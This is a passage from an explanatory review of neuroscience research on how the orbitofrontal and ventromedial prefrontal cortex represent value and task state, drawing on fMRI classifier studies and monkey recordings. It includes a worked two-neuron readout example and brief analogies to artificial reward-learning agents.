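Participants chose correctly 91% of the time, but they were slower when the irrelevant feature favored the other cloud. The delay grew with the number of points that feature would have been worth. When both features favored the same cloud, a high value on the irrelevant feature made them faster. The same effects appeared in another 21 people tested outside the scanner.

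The scanner measured blood oxygen, which follows neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Moneta and colleagues selected vmPFC voxels whose activity rose with value. They then trained a classifier, which serves as a readout, to tell from the pattern across these voxels whether the expected value was 30, 50 or 70. The training used simpler trials in which the clouds had only the relevant feature. The classifier was right about 35% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, which is a small but reliable difference (p = 0.003).

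Another classifier could tell from the same voxels whether color or motion was relevant. This is the more informative result, because the two contexts had the same average value and Moneta and colleagues had selected the voxels for value alone. But they acknowledge that a classifier could also identify the context from a region that only distinguished particular colors and directions.

The two signals were related. On trials where the context classifier gave a higher probability to the correct context, the value classifier gave a higher probability to the correct value (p = 0.002). Cleaner data on some trials might produce such a link by helping both classifiers, but other results are harder to explain this way:

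- A high irrelevant value weakened the signal for the relevant one (p = 0.015). The lost probability tended to go to the irrelevant value and not to the remaining option, as if the two values were competing.
- A separate classifier tracked the irrelevant value. When its signal was strong, the relevant value's signal tended to be weak. The evidence for this overall trend was marginal (p = 0.063), but the trend was smaller on trials with a strong context signal (p = 0.022).
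- When the two features favored different clouds, people made more errors if a weak context signal coincided with a strong signal for the irrelevant value (p = 0.012).
- People with a weaker link between context and value signals were slowed more by conflicting features. The correlation was −0.39, so this link accounts for about 15% of the differences between people.

Together, these results suggest that context helps determine which values dominate. It seems to work a little like the switch between reward heads in artificial agents that have a separate head for each task, except that the values for the other task never turn off completely. This interpretation rests on correlations, since nobody changed the context signal to see whether the value signal would change too.

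### A study that found value but little sign of the state

Vaidya, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Neural representation of abstract task structure during generalization*, got a different result in a task where people had to work out the state. Participants played a photographer selling pictures in three goblin kingdoms with different tastes. Each kingdom had three scenes, and participants had to infer which scenes belonged together from which pictures sold well in each. They then learned how well new types of picture sold in one scene from each kingdom, and had to predict sales in the other six scenes without feedback. The 16 people who went on to the scanner were right 96% of the time on their first attempt at each new combination, so they had learned which scenes belonged together.

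Vaidya and colleagues found that scenes from the same kingdom produced similar patterns of activity in parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex. In the OFC as a whole, the patterns reflected expected value but not the kingdom. A finer search found some signs of the kingdom in the central OFC, so there is limited evidence that the OFC represents it.

The results may differ because the scans began after participants had made their first predictions. Vaidya and colleagues suggest that the OFC may matter more while people are forming a map or are unsure of the current state. This would fit the rat experiments in which the OFC seemed most important when an animal had to combine pieces of knowledge for the first time. The studies also examined different tissue, because Moneta and colleagues looked only at vmPFC voxels that responded to value.

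### How neurons can be shared and readouts independent

Scans can't show whether individual neurons carry both kinds of information, but electrodes can. In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) recorded from 68 units (single neurons or small clusters) in the OFC of one monkey and 342 in another. On each trial, a monkey saw an offer of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 drops of juice. To accept, it had to keep its eyes on a point for several seconds, which takes effort, and it could reject the offer at any time by looking away.

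Many units responded to both the size of the offer and the monkey's choice, about as many as we would expect if the two sensitivities were independent. There was no sign of separate groups of "value neurons" and "choice neurons", and units with similar responses didn't cluster in space.

Two imaginary neurons are enough to show how other parts of the brain could still separate the signals. Let v be the number of drops, and let c be 1 if the monkey accepts and −1 if it rejects. Suppose the neurons fire at rates of

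r1 = 10 + 2v − c and r2 = 10 + v + 2c.

If we plot r1 against r2, a larger offer moves the point in the direction (2, 1), and a change from rejecting to accepting moves it in the direction (−1, 2). These directions are at right angles. A readout that measures movement along one of them is therefore unaffected by movement along the other:

v = (2r1 + r2 − 30)/5 and c = (−r1 + 2r2 − 10)/5.

| Offer and choice | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Value readout | Choice readout |
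|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 drops, accepted | 17 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 drops, rejected | 19 | 12 | 4 | −1 |
| 8 drops, accepted | 25 | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| 8 drops, rejected | 27 | 16 | 8 | −1 |

Neuron 2 fires at 16 both when 4 drops are accepted and when 8 drops are rejected, so its firing rate alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Combining the firing rates of both neurons separates them, using the same weights on every trial.

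Value and choice can be separated even if their directions aren't exactly at right angles. If the angle between them is θ and the neurons have equal, independent noise, the noise in a value readout that ignores choice is multiplied by 1/sin θ. The noise doubles at 30°, and separation is impossible only at 0°. In the recordings, the directions for different variables were at most modestly correlated, so a downstream circuit could separate them.

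The directions also stayed stable for a while and then changed abruptly. Offer size had one direction for about half a second while the offer was on the screen, and a different, weaker one for roughly the next three seconds. Just before a new trial, information about the previous trial moved to a nearly perpendicular set of directions, which would help keep old and new offers separate. A readout fitted at one stage of the trial, with its weights then fixed, would therefore largely miss offer size at another stage. This change in direction could be useful if different circuits need the information at different times.

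The researchers calculated these readouts, and no one has shown that the brain uses them. Kimmel and colleagues recorded the units over many sessions and combined them afterwards. They found no evidence that a unit's response to an offer predicted whether the monkey would accept it. The choice signal appeared only after most rejections had happened, so it probably reflected the decision rather than causing it.

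### A value code that changes with the state

In the two-neuron example, value has the same direction whatever the monkey chooses. Elston and Wallis (2025), in *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit*, found that the direction can depend on the state of the task. Their two monkeys saw a cue for state A or state B and then chose between pictures. In state A, for example, a lollipop was worth four drops of juice and a postbox was worth one. In state B, the values were reversed. The monkeys chose the better picture on at least 93% of trials, so they took the state into account.

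Hippocampal neurons distinguished the states when the cue appeared, while OFC neurons did so mainly at the time of choice. Between these moments, the two regions' rhythms of four to eight cycles per second became more synchronized, and statistical tests suggested that the influence ran mostly from the hippocampus to the OFC. Elston and Wallis conclude that the hippocampus identifies the state and the OFC uses it to work out values. They didn't interfere with either region, so the evidence for these roles is indirect.

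The hippocampus and the OFC both kept the values in the same order along a line, but the line's direction changed between states, by 34° in the hippocampus and 77° in the OFC. A readout aligned with the value line in state A would detect about 83% (cos 34°) of a change in value in state B in the hippocampus, but only about 22% (cos 77°) in the OFC. The activity of some OFC neurons varied with value in one state but not in the other.

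Elston and Wallis see this as a challenge to the common-currency theory. It is, if that theory requires every OFC neuron to treat value the same way in every situation. But a general value signal could still be available to other regions. Let a and b be directions of length 1 for value in the two states, with an angle θ between them. The readout

w = (a + b)/(1 + cos θ)

gives the right value in both states, as long as the change of state doesn't itself shift activity along w. At 77°, its noise is only about 28% greater than that of the best readout for a single state. A researcher who trained a readout only in state A would have no reason to find w. This is close to the problem in the vault example, where training on one kind of situation left the evaluator's behavior in another kind open.

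Moneta and colleagues trained their vmPFC value classifier on color and motion trials together, so it could have worked even if value were encoded along a different direction in each context. Their results show that the same voxels carry information about value in both contexts, but not that they encode it in the same way.

Earlier monkey studies found that the OFC's value code did not change when the available juices did. Elston and Wallis attribute the difference to their task, which gave the same picture conflicting values and so forced the monkeys to distinguish the states. This is plausible, but they didn't run a version without the conflict to test it.

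Separate directions can also show which option a value belongs to. If the values of a left and a right offer shared one direction, the population's response would depend only on their sum, and 6 drops on the left with 2 on the right would produce the same response as the reverse. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, found partly separate directions for the two sides in all five reward-related regions they examined in monkeys. Because the directions partly overlap, something learned about value on one side can still carry over to the other. An earlier paper, *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space*, reports that monkeys chose more accurately in sessions where the directions were more separate.

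The brain may also separate signals in time. Veselic, Muller and colleagues (2025), in *A cognitive map for value-guided choice in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, found that monkey vmPFC neurons carried both the value of the chosen option and a map-like code for the space of possible choices, but on different cycles of a slow rhythm. The map resembled the regular grid that some neurons form as an animal moves through a room. A human imaging study, *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making*, found no such grid in the vmPFC. It suggests that the region may mostly represent a simple difference in value when a task relies heavily on tracking values, but cautions against reading much into a negative result.

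### Values for sights and sounds

Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, asked whether the brain uses the same code for the value of sights and sounds. Twenty people chose between two tones, two colored patterns, or a tone and a pattern, while the chances of reward kept changing. In the left OFC, activity followed the value of sounds in one area and the value of patterns in another, about 2 cm away. In the vmPFC, the areas for sounds and patterns overlapped.

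Classifiers trained on the values of sounds were also tested on the values of patterns, and the other way round, which is a much better test of a shared code than overlap is. They did better than chance in the vmPFC but not in the OFC, where they generalized only from one sound to another and from one pattern to another.

To check whether the OFC was just responding to different senses, Dang and colleagues used the same sounds and patterns in a task where participants followed instructions to keep or switch their last choice. The sense-specific OFC activity disappeared, so it seems to depend on people working out values.

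The evidence for separate OFC areas is tentative. In a cross-check with separate data, the "sound" area responded at 0.57 to the value of sounds and 0.47 to the value of patterns, while the "pattern" area responded at 0.50 to the value of sounds and 0.60 to the value of patterns. The combined result was significant (p = 0.005), but neither area's difference was significant by itself. The classifier analysis wasn't part of the original plan, and an earlier study with a similar approach had found sense-specific values only in sensory areas. The vmPFC also remained active in the instructed task, so its general signal may partly reflect which option people chose rather than how much they valued it.

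If the result holds up, the brain has something like both designs that engineers have tried. One part of the frontal lobe would keep values tied to the senses they came from, which helps when a particular sight or sound changes in value. Another part would put values on a common scale so that they can be compared. Artificial networks trained to maximize reward also develop units that mix value with task state, according to the review *Representational spaces in orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Moneta, Grossman and Schuck, 2024), which shares its lead author with the vmPFC study. An agent can therefore learn to pursue reward without a separate part that represents only value.

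### What scans average out

Each voxel contains many neurons. Suppose a voxel contained 100,000, and each was equally likely to fire more or less by one unit when value rose. Most of these changes would cancel, and the average would typically change by 1/√100,000, or about 0.003 units. The scanner would barely detect this change, even if the neurons represented value perfectly. Real neurons may be less evenly balanced, but the lack of clustering in Kimmel and colleagues' recordings suggests that cancellation is a serious problem. It may help explain why the vmPFC classifier did only slightly better than guessing. It is also a reason not to put much weight on the absence of a state signal in Vaidya and colleagues' OFC results.

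Averaging across neurons also hides how the signals are organized. If half the neurons in a voxel represented only value and the other half only context, a scan could look the same as if every neuron represented both. Recordings in monkeys suggest that individual neurons represent both, but Rao and colleagues caution that value signals appear in the vmPFC and medial OFC in people and in the central OFC in monkeys, so the recordings may not apply to the tissue scanned in people.

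Even a perfect recording can't show whether the brain uses the information a classifier finds in it. A readout can likewise extract facts from a network that play no part in its behavior. In OthelloGPT, researchers tested for this by changing the activity along one direction, and the predicted moves changed to match. The nearest equivalent in monkeys is much cruder. Barack describes experiments in which electrically stimulating the OFC while one option was on display made monkeys favor the other. This is good evidence that OFC activity affects choice, but the current disturbs neurons around the electrode regardless of what they represent, so it can't show which direction in their activity the rest of the brain uses as value.
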